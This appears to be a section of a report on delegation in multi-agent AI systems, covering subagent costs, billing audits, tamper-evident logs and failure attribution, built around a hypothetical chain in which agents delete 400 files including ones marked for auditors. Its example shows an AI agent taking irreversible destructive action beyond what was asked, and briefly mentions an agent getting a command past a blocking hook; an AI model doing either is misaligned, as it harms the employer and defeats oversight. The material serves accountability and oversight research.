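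The team still did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. Its typical conversation used 2.8 to 6.1 times as many output tokens. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). The rule predicted a gain in the two cases where a single agent was clearly below 45%, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, while typically using 5.5 times as many tokens.

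Yang and Shi disclose that the team had a serious handicap. The orchestrator couldn't see the exact definitions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered actions that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. A corrected version raised the share to 72% in a small trial (13 of 18 orders), but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with it. The models were also small or mid-range. The study is good evidence against this design, but weaker evidence against teams in general. Yang and Shi also summarise a stricter test by Tran and Kiela (2026), who gave one agent and several agents the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent was best or tied at every budget except the smallest.

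Average token use per agent can make large teams look cheaper than they are, because the customer pays for the total. In software development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. Total consumption kept rising as the team grew past eight.

### When delegation saves money

The clearest saving comes from keeping long material out of the main agent's context. If A reads 50,000 tokens of test logs, it reads them again on every later call. Each rereading costs $0.20 without caching, or $0.02 if cached tokens are a tenth of the price. If a subagent reads the logs and returns an 800-token summary, A avoids nearly all of this cost. The subagent adds $0.115 in overhead, so delegation saves money after one more call without caching, or after six with it. Caching weakens the financial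 case for subagents, though a shorter context may still help A work reliably.

Delegating to a cheaper model can also save money. Let W be the cost of a job on A's model, and q the price of the cheaper model as a fraction of A's. Delegation costs $0.115 + qW, so it saves money when W is more than $0.115/(1 − q). If the other model costs a quarter as much, delegation saves money on any job above about 15 cents. If A has to redo a fraction f of the jobs itself, delegation still saves money while f is below 1 − q − $0.115/W. If each job costs $1 on A's model, A could redo 63% of them and still break even. But this counts only mistakes that A notices and can repair, and redoing a job can't bring back the auditors' files.

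The cheaper model may be better used as the orchestrator than in the subagents, where people usually put it. On a web research test, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak subagents and a strong orchestrator, with models from all three companies they tried. In Claude Code, a subagent that a user defines runs on the main conversation's model by default, so there is no saving unless the user or Claude chooses a cheaper one.

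Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* treats ten or more files to explore, or three or more independent pieces of work, as a strong sign that subagents are worth using. It recommends staying in the main conversation for small tasks, edits to the same file, and sequences in which each step needs the full output of the previous one. An alternative is to give one agent several skills, which are sets of instructions it loads as needed. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this can come close to the performance of several agents with far fewer tokens and less delay. Beyond a certain number of skills, the agent gets worse at choosing the right one, mainly when the skills are similar.

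None of these reasons applied when A forwarded the shared folder request to B. For about the same cost, A could have started a reviewer, given it the employee's original message and the list of files to delete, and asked it to look for mistakes before anyone deleted anything.

The evidence on whether such checks work is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that agents overlooked something established earlier in the task in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, but in only 8.3% when an orchestrator combined the results. Yang and Shi found no measurable reduction in wrong database changes, although their team included a policy adviser. The adviser answered questions when the orchestrator asked and could not block a change.

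### Who pays, and how to check the bill

In Claude Code, subagents' requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation. If an employer pays for the session, it pays for every agent in the tree, although the employee made the request and the model may have decided to delegate. Extra handoffs bring the AI developer revenue when customers pay by the token, but under a flat subscription the developer pays for the extra computing. If A calls another company's agent, the employer pays whatever price the two companies have agreed, and may never learn how many model calls the work took.

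An employer that makes all its calls directly can add up the token counts and compare them with the invoice. Yang and Shi did this for a trial run and calculated $6.87 for Google, which billed $6.86, and $1.67 for OpenAI, which billed $1.69. Their check relied on the providers' own token counts, which a provider could exaggerate. The check is harder when a broker, a service that chooses among providers, sits between the harness and the models. The broker could substitute a cheaper model or charge for calls that never happened.

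Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, propose a system called TokenProv for such cases. It works in five steps:

1. The user signs an authorisation that lists the permitted models and prices, and sets limits on the number of calls, retries, tokens and total spending.
2. The harness gives every model call its own identifier and signs a record that links it to the authorisation.
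3. The harness and the broker both sign when the call passes between them, and so do the broker and the provider.
4. The provider signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge.
5. An auditor checks that each call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt, and that each receipt belongs to such a call. The auditor then recalculates the total.

Matching each call to exactly one receipt catches a fraud that checking receipts individually would miss. In the worked example, B's first call costs $0.052 and its second $0.063. A broker could submit the second call's receipt twice and leave out the first. Both entries would be copies of a genuine receipt and the number of calls would be right, but the employer would pay about a cent too much. When matching receipts to calls, the auditor would find one call with two receipts and another with none.

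Du and colleagues tested TokenProv on five small open models. For requests of eight calls each, it added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing while the request ran, plus some work afterwards. With one of the models, these requests took about 19 seconds. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts in 100 simulated attacks of up to 16 attempts each. A simpler scheme that checked only the signature on each record accepted the first attempt in every attack.

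The scheme can also require evidence, from protected hardware or a cryptographic proof, that the named model did the work. The proofs that Du and colleagues timed covered much less, mainly the arithmetic of the charges and the links between some of the records. The auditor also failed to catch two kinds of collusion, accepting the bill in all 500 trials of each. In one, the harness and the broker together concealed that a call had taken place. In the other, both conspired with the provider to produce a consistent false record.

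Du and colleagues also point out that a correct bill can include redundant calls. The chain A, B, C would pass the audit if all six calls took place at the agreed prices, even though B contributed nothing. The employer's best protection is the limit on calls in the authorisation. If the authorisation had allowed only the two calls A needed to do the job itself, the six-call chain would have failed the audit, but only after C had deleted the files.

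## What the logs must record at each handoff

An investigator can check a bill using token counts, but needs to know what each agent told the next to explain why the auditors' files are gone. Monitoring software usually stores this information in spans. A span is a timed record of one piece of work, such as a model call or a deletion, with a pointer to the span that caused it (its parent). A trace is the full set of linked spans for one request.

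### Four spans or ten

Suppose A handles the shared folder alone, using a single command to find and delete the files. The trace has four spans: one for A's whole run, one for the model call in which A writes the command, one for the deletion, and one for the model call in which A reads the result and replies to the employee.

When the request goes through A, B and C, the trace has ten spans: three agents, six model calls and the same deletion. A chain of n agents produces 3n + 1 spans if each makes two model calls and only the last one acts. (A harness may also log each tool call that starts another agent, which would bring the total to twelve.)

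| Span | Parent | What happens | Where the text mentions the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A runs | The employee's request |
| 2 | 1 | A's model writes to B | The request and A's message |
| 3 | 1 | B runs | A's message |
| 4 | 3 | B's model writes to C | A's message, but not B's |
| 5 | 3 | C runs | Nowhere |
| 6 | 5 | C's model writes the command | Nowhere |
| 7 | 5 | The harness deletes 400 files | Nowhere |
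| 8 | 5 | C's model reports to B | Nowhere |
| 9 | 3 | B's model reports to A | A's message, which B's model reads again |
| 10 | 1 | A's model replies to the employee | The request, which A's model reads again |

Span 4 is the most important because, if the harness saves text, it contains both the message B received and the shorter one B wrote. Without text, the trace has ten spans, each with a name, a start and end time and perhaps a token count. They show that A started B, B started C, and C deleted the files. They would look the same if the employee had never mentioned the auditors. The four spans from A working alone, saved with their text, would be better evidence than these ten.

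A chain also needs more text to show what went wrong with the same certainty. If A works alone, the request and the command are enough. In the chain, they show that the exception disappeared but not which agent dropped it.

### The fields that link the records

The table lists the fields a log needs at each handoff, with the entries for the one from B to C.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can't tell without it |
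|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | The same number on all ten spans | Which records belong to this request |
| Parent span | Span 3 | What caused C to run |
| Requesting agent | B | Who gave C its instruction |
| Receiving agent | C, with its model and version | Which system to examine |
| User | The employee | Whose request it was |
| Task text | B's message | Whether the instruction had changed |
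| Permissions in force | Delete any file in the folder, without asking | Whether software could have stopped C |
| Approval | None requested | Whether a person agreed to the deletion |
| Result | 400 deletions, with file names and marks | What the damage was |
| Time | Start and end | What else was happening |

Some of these details are hard to reconstruct later. A user can change permissions during a session, so the settings an investigator finds the next day may differ from the ones C had. The auditors' marks may have disappeared with the files, unless the harness logged them or the employer has a backup.

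Even a complete set of links may not show whether an action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from what supported it. The link from B's message to C's deletion shows why C acted, but whether the message justified the deletion depends on what the employee had asked for.

The storage service also keeps a log, organised by account. If all three agents share one account, its log lists all 400 deletions under the same name. The harness's trace may still identify C, but somebody has to match the two logs by time, which works if nothing else was running. If A was also clearing out old drafts in the same folder, the times overlap and an investigator may be unable to tell which agent deleted a particular file. Separate accounts would solve this, as would access tokens that name the agent as well as the employee.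 The harness could also send the trace identifier with each request, provided the storage service records it.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies how software should label agents' work. Under these conventions, the runs of A, B and C would each be an "invoke_agent" span, the deletion would be an "execute_tool" span, and the six model calls would typically be "chat" spans.

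The only fields OpenTelemetry always requires for an agent's run are the names of the operation and the model's provider. It also calls for the agent's name, version and identifier where available, and recommends recording token counts. The chat history and standing instructions are opt-in, so a harness that follows the defaults would leave out all the text in the last column of the ten-span table.

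The conventions have no dedicated field for the user, the permissions in force, an approval or the requesting agent, although the parent span usually identifies that agent. Deployers can add their own fields, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

Tracing also comes from performance monitoring, where engineers often keep only a sample of the traces. A sample is enough to explain why a website is slow, but an investigator needs the one trace in which the files disappeared. OpenTelemetry lists fields that can help software decide which traces to keep, such as the operation, the provider and the model, but none of them distinguishes a request to delete files from a request to read them.

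The format is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 of the conventions separates calls to remote agents from runs of local ones. The distinction matters for accountability because the span for a remote call covers only the caller's side. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development", and the repository had no official release as of August 21. An employer that keeps logs for several years may therefore have the same information under different field names.

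Monitoring products add their own requirements. Honeycomb's, for example, requires a conversation identifier to group all the traces from one session with an agent. This is convenient for replaying a session, but the identifier alone can't separate two requests the employee makes in the same conversation.

### When a log can support a verdict

Nian and colleagues, whose definition of accountability appeared earlier, work backwards from the verdict an investigator wants to reach. A full verdict states what the action was, in what context it took place, whether it complied with a given policy, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part requires a different property of the log:

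- Action recoverability means that the log has enough detail to reconstruct an action. An entry that C ran a delete command, without the file names, covers the action but doesn't make it recoverable.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the log includes the retries, approvals and handoffs around an action. If a hook blocked C's first command and C got a second one through, both should appear.
- Policy checkability means that the log has the information needed to decide mechanically whether an agent broke a rule.
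- Responsibility attribution means that an investigator can follow the chain from the agent that acted back to the person who asked.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody can change the log unnoticed.

Nian and colleagues measure lifecycle coverage by both the share of phases in the log and the total length of the missing ones. They need both measures because a log that lacks one phase in ten may be missing a single step or a thousand. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that wasn't logged. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell them apart.

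For responsibility, they define attribution completeness as the share of relevant actions for which the log reveals the whole chain, and attribution chain depth as the average number of parties it reveals. They count from the agent that acted and stop at the first break, so records from beyond the break don't contribute to the score. In the shared folder, the chain for the deletion is C, B, A and the employee. If the two handoffs also count as actions, the scores are:

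| Links in the log | Deletion | B starts C | A starts B | Completeness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| All except the one from B to A | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| None, only the party that acted | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Depth is hard to compare between systems. If A works alone, a perfect log has a depth of only 2, while a log that identifies just 5 of the 11 parties behind a deletion in a ten-agent chain scores 5 for that action. Completeness is more informative, but it measures only who passed on the task. A log without any task text could score 1.00 for completeness and still not show who dropped the exception. Task text affects a separate measure, record fidelity, and only if the deployer counts it among the fields needed to reconstruct a handoff.

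### How one missing field can block a verdict

Nian and colleagues also prove that if software checks a rule that needs a field missing from every relevant record, the result is undecidable rather than "comply" or "violate", however many records there are.

To check the rule that no agent may delete a file marked for the auditors without the employee's approval, software needs each deleted file's name, how it was marked when it was deleted, and any approval. If the log format has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the employee approved the 30 deletions, no matter how many actions it records.

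The proof is that a rule is decidable only if the log contains every field it requires, so one missing field makes it undecidable. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result. It also treats each required field as necessary in every case, which is too strict for conditional rules. If C had deleted only unmarked files, the log could have established compliance without an approval field. The proposition is still useful as a design check, because an employer can check before deployment whether the log has a field for everything its rules mention. If two of its three rules depend on approvals and the log has no field for them, the employer can reliably check at most one.

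The proposition doesn't cover the employee's actual request. The employee wrote "Keep anything marked for the auditors" in a chat, and software can check that only if somebody turns it into a rule about particular files. Nian and colleagues list rules that depend on meaning as an open problem.

### What the experiments measured

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools they built themselves. None of the results measures a complete audit or involves a commercial system.

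Agent Audit, a program that scans source code without running it, produced the 617 security findings from six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 findings as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's input without checking it. The findings are security weaknesses, not gaps in logs. They may still be relevant because a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, though this argument is indirect, if plausible. The raw count may also include many false positives. A later version of the tool automatically classified 615 of its 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as likely false positives. Most of those reflected deliberate choices in OpenClaw's design, so the rate may not carry over to the six projects.

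The 8.3 milliseconds is the median delay added by Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools. Aegis examines each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review, and writes a signed record of the decision. Nian and colleagues measured the delay over 1,000 consecutive calls, and it was 23.1 milliseconds or less for 99% of them. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The delay is negligible compared with a model call that takes several seconds, although calls held for review take longer. However, Aegis records only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of delegation behind it, so B's part in the deletions would remain unclear.

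When there are no logs, an auditor can still estimate which agent wrote which part of a text if the agents used a method called implicit execution tracing. The method slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which the auditor needs to identify the agent. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test without any agent names, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, while other methods reached about 4% at most.

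This method works only on text that survives. In the shared folder, the employee has only one message, from A, saying that the clean-up is finished. A wrote all of it, so the method would presumably identify A and reveal nothing about what B told C. The method also requires control over how the model picks its words, which an employer that rents a model from an AI developer may not have.

### Delegation identifiers

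A trace can also break when an agent queues a job and finishes it later, or retries after an error, because the new work may start a new trace. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes an identifier that doesn't depend on the trace. The paper uses "delegation" to mean a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent, and a single grant can cover many traces.

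They first prove that ordinary logs can't always show which grant an action belongs to. Suppose the employee gives A two jobs at the same time, and the log shows six actions across two traces and several tools. One investigator assigns all the actions in the first trace to the first job. Another assigns all the actions in the document store to that job. Both assignments fit the log, because nothing in it records which job an action was for. In general, if a log has no field for the grant, changing the assignment doesn't change the log, so no analysis of the log can settle which assignment is right. Like the result on undecidable rules, this follows almost directly from its assumptions. It shows that the log has to record the grant for each action while the agents are working.

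The proposal relies on a gateway, a piece of software through which agents reach their tools. The gateway handles an identifier as follows:

1. It creates an identifier when a person or service grants authority to an agent, and stores it with the grantor's verified identity and the time.
2. When an agent passes work to another, it can create a new identifier that points to the old one as its parent.
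3. It attaches the current identifier to every tool call.
4. It translates each tool's own operations into a common set of actions, such as read, write and share.
5. If a call arrives without an identifier, it records the grant as unknown instead of leaving the field blank.

Mishra and Sharad call their key requirement "closure", meaning that an investigator can start with one identifier and retrieve everything done under it and all its descendants. In the shared folder example, a search for the employee's grant to A would also return C's deletions, even if B had started C in a separate trace.

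The tests mainly used simulated activity, with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. When agents read from several tools in parallel, grouping records by trace recovered a median of 6% of the actions under a grant. The median was 4% when agents often had to retry, and 100% when agents started other agents, because each grant in that simulation happened to produce one connected trace. Existing traces may therefore be enough for a chain like A, B and C inside one harness, and the identifiers are more useful when work is spread over separate systems.

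Their own method scored perfectly on the actions that passed through the gateway, but they acknowledge that its design guarantees this. The results for the strongest alternative, which combines traces, sessions and time windows, are unclear. A table shows it recovering every action even in its worst cases, while the text gives 79% for one type of work. The recovery score also doesn't penalise a method for mixing two jobs together. The measured overhead was small. Each record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added at most 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls in a small trial.

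The proposal deliberately leaves out prompts and file contents. In the shared folder case, it could produce a reliable list of the 400 deleted files, with the employee's name and the chain of agents, but not the sentence that B left out. Mishra and Sharad also suggest flagging a grant when its agents start to touch more sensitive material without a new approval. If the storage service had labelled the auditors' files as restricted, the deletions might have triggered such a flag, but the files would already be gone because the gateway only observes.

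### Claimed and attested identity

An agent's identity in a log is claimed if the agent supplied its own name, and attested if a separate party, such as a gateway that verified the connection, confirmed it. The fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions are mostly claims. The application supplies the agent's name, and the monitoring software infers the provider's name, which may be wrong because an intermediary may have sent the call elsewhere.

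In Mishra and Sharad's records, the gateway fills in the user, the grant, the tool and the time from its own observations, and treats any labels an agent adds as hints. If a label contradicts what the gateway observed, the gateway's value takes priority, and the log can keep the conflict as a warning. The same identifier appearing with two different users would also be a warning, because it suggests that somebody has copied it.

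What attestation can verify depends on how the agents run. If A, B and C are three loops in one program with one account, a gateway outside the program can verify only the program and has to rely on the harness to identify which loop made the call. The harness is still a better source than the models, because it tracks which loop it is running, whereas a model can repeat a false name it read on a web page. Attestation also covers only who sent a message, so a fully verified B would still have sent C the wrong instruction.

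### Logs that reveal tampering

Whoever keeps a log may have a reason to change it. If the maker of B stores the records, it could add the missing exception to B's message and make C look responsible. Nian and colleagues rank protections against this. The lowest level is an ordinary file or database that anyone with access can edit. The next is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Hash-chained logs and signed logs rank above that.

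A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. With H for the hash function, a log of the shared folder might contain:

- Record 1, "A to B: delete unopened files, keep anything marked for the auditors", with h₁ = H(record 1)
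- Record 2, "B to C: delete unopened files", with h₂ = H(record 2, h₁)
- Record 3, "C deleted 400 files", with h₃ = H(record 3, h₂)

If someone adds the exception to record 2, h₂ no longer matches it. If they also correct h₂, h₃ no longer matches. They could recalculate the whole chain, but then h₃ would differ from any copy an outsider had kept. Without an outside copy, a person who controls the log could rewrite all of it undetected, or delete record 3, since the first two records still form a valid chain.

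Signing the records makes them harder to rewrite. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for each record or batch, and anyone with the matching public key can use that code to check the records without trusting the system that stores them. But if the maker of B holds the secret key, it can sign an altered version, so it is better for someone with no stake in the outcome to hold the key. Signing late doesn't help much either. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added the day after the deletion shows only that nobody has changed the log since then.

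None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Suppose the harness logs 400 deletions because C's command named 400 files, but the storage service refused ten of them. A signed hash chain would preserve the wrong count. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. An investigator can catch such errors only by comparing the log with an independent source, such as the storage service's own records. Even that comparison can fail if the parties who keep the different records cooperate in falsifying them, as Du and colleagues found with their billing records.

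Such protection seems rare in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent traces and related subjects, and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering or records attested by a separate party. They caution that their selection wasn't exhaustive.

### What it costs to keep the logs

The links between records take up little space. At 588 bytes each, the ten spans would need less than six kilobytes. Text needs more, especially if the harness saves the whole prompt for every model call, because each prompt repeats earlier material. With the figures from the cost example, the six calls involve 70,800 tokens, or about 283 kilobytes at four bytes per token. If the harness saves each message and result once and refers back to it, the total falls to about 5,200 tokens, or 21 kilobytes, plus a copy of the standing instructions. At 1,000 such requests a day, saving whole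 prompts would take 103 gigabytes a year, and saving each item once would take about 8. Neither is a large expense for most employers.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A request may contain salaries, medical details or the name of someone under investigation, and a log lets people who had no part in the job read them. Delegation also creates more copies of this information. In the ten-span trace, the instruction about the auditors appears in six spans, so erasing it would require finding all six. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with data protection rules that limit how much personal data an organisation may collect. They suggest recording selectively, blacking out sensitive parts or encrypting the text, but they don't establish which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit.

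As a partial compromise for forwarding, the log can keep only a hash of each task message, which lets an investigator check whether an agent passed on the text unchanged. In the shared folder example, the hashes of B's incoming and outgoing messages would differ, so the investigator would know to look at B. The hashes wouldn't show what B had changed, and B might have had good reason to shorten the message. Short messages also need a secret value mixed into the hash, since otherwise someone could guess the text and check the guess.

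The employer also has to decide how long to keep the text. Deleting it early protects the people it mentions, but nobody may notice it is missing until auditors ask for it, perhaps months later. Some laws set minimum periods, which a later section covers. A hash chain complicates deletion, because removing a record breaks the link to the next one. To avoid this, the employer can build the chain from hashes of the texts and store the texts separately, so that deleting a text on schedule leaves the chain intact.

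### Logs held by different companies

If B belongs to another company, the ten-span trace is split between at least two companies. The employer has spans 1, 2 and 10, plus its own record of the call to B, and the other company has the rest. If C belongs to a third company, no single company has both the employee's request and the command that deleted the files.

To join the parts, the companies have to pass a common trace identifier with each request and agree on what the fields mean. They also have to keep the same traces. If two companies each keep one trace in ten and choose independently, both will have only about one trace in a hundred. People can also break the connection. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent's output ends up in a ticketing system that strips out the record of its source.

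Even if the identifiers match, a company may not want to hand over its prompts, or may have promised other customers not to. Nian and colleagues leave open how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing all of it. A more modest step is for both sides to sign a fingerprint of every message they exchange. B's company could not then deny that the message it received contained the exception. But the employer would still need B's company to produce the text of what B told C, and B's company has the most to lose from doing so.

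## How a failure is traced to the step that caused it

An investigator who has every message in a delegation chain still has to work out which step caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. A person or a model reads the trace of a failed task and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The shared folder trace takes only a few minutes to read, but most traces are harder. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), labeling 184 failure logs took three experts about 84 hours, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

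### The counterfactual test

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step by asking whether the task would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that point. The test has four parts:

1. Find a step at which an agent made a mistake.
2. Replace the mistake with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones to fit.
3. If the task now succeeds, the mistake is decisive.
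4. If several mistakes pass the test, choose the earliest.

Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

In the shared folder example, C would probably have kept the 30 marked files if B's message had included the exception for the auditors, so B's omission passes the test. C's deletion also passes, because deleting only the 370 unmarked files would have saved the marked ones. B acted first, so under the rule its omission counts as the cause.

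But the test applies only to mistakes, so someone must first decide whether C made one. C did if judged by the employee's request, but not if judged by the instruction it received. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tells its model to judge each action by the requirements and information the agent had at that step, which would clear C immediately.

The definition of a mistake matters even more for A, which passed on the whole request. A could also have told B to copy the exception word for word, or sent a list of the 370 files, and either would probably have saved the auditors' files. An investigator who counts a missed precaution as a mistake will trace the failure to A, because A acted before B.

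### When there is more than one answer

Suppose the chain had also included a reviewer, D, who had the employee's original message and was supposed to check C's list before the deletion, but approved all 400 files. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, B is still responsible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would name D instead, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent is supposed to catch earlier errors, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses one. Their rule helps an engineer who wants to know why the safeguard failed, but it could let B's maker avoid blame for a faulty message because someone else should have caught it.

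The test can also fail to identify anyone. Suppose B starts two agents at the same time and tells both to clear the whole folder, leaving the exception out of each message. Correcting only one message wouldn't save the files that should have been kept, because the other agent would still delete them. Neither omission is therefore decisive, although B plainly caused the loss. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that agents take turns, so it doesn't cover this case.

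Experts also disagree about real logs. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code.

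These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about the main cause, since the experts could mark as many steps as they liked and some may have been stricter than others. When Chen and colleagues asked for a single agent and step, their experts agreed fairly well before any discussion (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, a model's answer can differ from the official label without being wrong.

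### How often models find the step

Who&When, a collection by Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 logs from 127 multi-agent systems that failed to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question. The other, a general-purpose team of five agents called Magentic-One, produced 58 of the logs. Its logs average about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the rest.

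The researchers compared three ways of using a model to find the agent and step that caused a failure. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names both. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it flags as a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

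| Method (with GPT-4o) | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question, the best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. These results came from different methods, and the best step score was less than three points above guessing.

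On the long logs, a combined method found the correct step in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then checked only that agent's steps. This used about 149,000 tokens per log. At the $4 per million input tokens assumed earlier, that is roughly $0.60, about five times B's cost for forwarding the request.

Tracing the failures was difficult partly because the logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. According to Chen and colleagues, developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures from such logs. In the shared-folder case, an output-only log would not show whether C's standing instructions also included the rule to keep the auditors' files. If they did, C ignored the rule, and an investigator who saw only the outputs could wrongly clear it.

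### Results since then

The best 2026 result on the same 184 logs among the studies discussed here comes from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. Their method identified the correct agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. Other high scores come from different data:

| Test | Logs | Best method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 real failures, outputs only | Best of three for each score | 53.5% | 14.2% |
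| Who&When, 2026 | The same 184 | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, 2026 | 220 real failures, inputs and outputs | Search with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 2026 | 300 failures caused by planted errors | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Even the two results on the same logs aren't fully comparable. Zhang and colleagues gave the short and long logs equal weight, while Deng and colleagues pooled them, so the more numerous short logs count for more. Pooling the 2025 results would raise the best step score from 14.2% to about 16.5%. Newer models also account for much of the gain. When Deng and colleagues reran the same binary search method with three 2026 models, it found the correct step in 31.5% to 37.5% of cases.

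DeFA adds a way to trace how information moves through the log. A model links each step to the earlier steps it relied on, picks out suspicious ones, follows their effects forward and then chooses one as the cause. In one case, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another misread it and missed a film at step 16, and the wrong count appeared in the answer at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16, because the table included the missing film.

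Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much the missing inputs matter. With full traces, their search method found the correct step in about 30% of cases. Removing the agents' inputs lowered this to 19%, and also removing the description of the system lowered it to 17%.

The 80.3% is the least comparable figure. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by planting errors in successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but these failures are probably easier to diagnose, since a planted error may stand out in an otherwise sound run. With the same model, the simple all-at-once method found the correct step in 69.7% of the planted failures but only 17.9% of the original ones.

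Attribution also takes more computation when logs are long. Luo and colleagues reran ten methods on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 traces averaging 156 steps. Their own method works backwards from the final result, following handoffs and distinctive numbers, identifiers or phrases that appear in more than one step. In their main tests, it was 1.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than the best of the ten and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The ten methods did not include DeFA.

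Repeated content can reveal communication between agents that the parent-child links in a trace miss. If two subagents of the same orchestrator exchange information through a shared notes file, those links connect each subagent to the orchestrator but not to the other. A file number that appears in one subagent's notes and then in the other's command suggests that information passed between them, though both may have read the number in the same document.

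Engineers can often use an answer that is off by a step or two, because it shows them where to look. In the shared folder, however, B's message and C's command are consecutive model calls, so an error of one step would blame the wrong agent. A score of 52.7% is useful for debugging but a poor basis for blaming a particular company. Zhang and colleagues found their methods more reliable across many failures. All three correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that most often made the decisive error. An employer could use such methods to find out whether agents in B's position often drop exceptions, even if it can't trust the result for any single failure.

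### Auditors that repeat an accusation

An employer that uses other companies' agents may receive only the agents' reports, which can contain accusations as well as evidence. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how this affects a model acting as auditor.

The experiment simulated a supply chain with six agents, from the certification of raw materials to delivery at a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five stages, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent saw only the information available to its own company and reported whether it had found a problem, what kind, which stage it suspected and what evidence it had. A different model then read the reports and named the stage where the defect began.

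Arslan originally set out to test whether agents flag fewer problems when responsibility is shared, and whether the effect grows with the number of companies. The experiment varied the number of companies (one, three or six), whether responsibility was individual or collective, and whether the instructions concerned responsibility or only documentation. It used 345,600 requests for each of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The results did not support the idea that the effect grows with the number of companies.

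In 95% of cases, the auditor named a stage that at least one agent had already suspected. When the agents were GPT-4.1 mini, none of them suspected the true stage in 59.5% of cases. The auditor was right in only 4.1% of those cases, while guessing among the five stages would have been right in 20%. When given the original documents instead of the reports, the same auditor was right in 60.3% of those cases.

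Arslan then deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" from each report. The table shows how often the auditor was right. The agents count as right if at least one of them suspected the correct step.

| Agents | Their suspicions | With the clause | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
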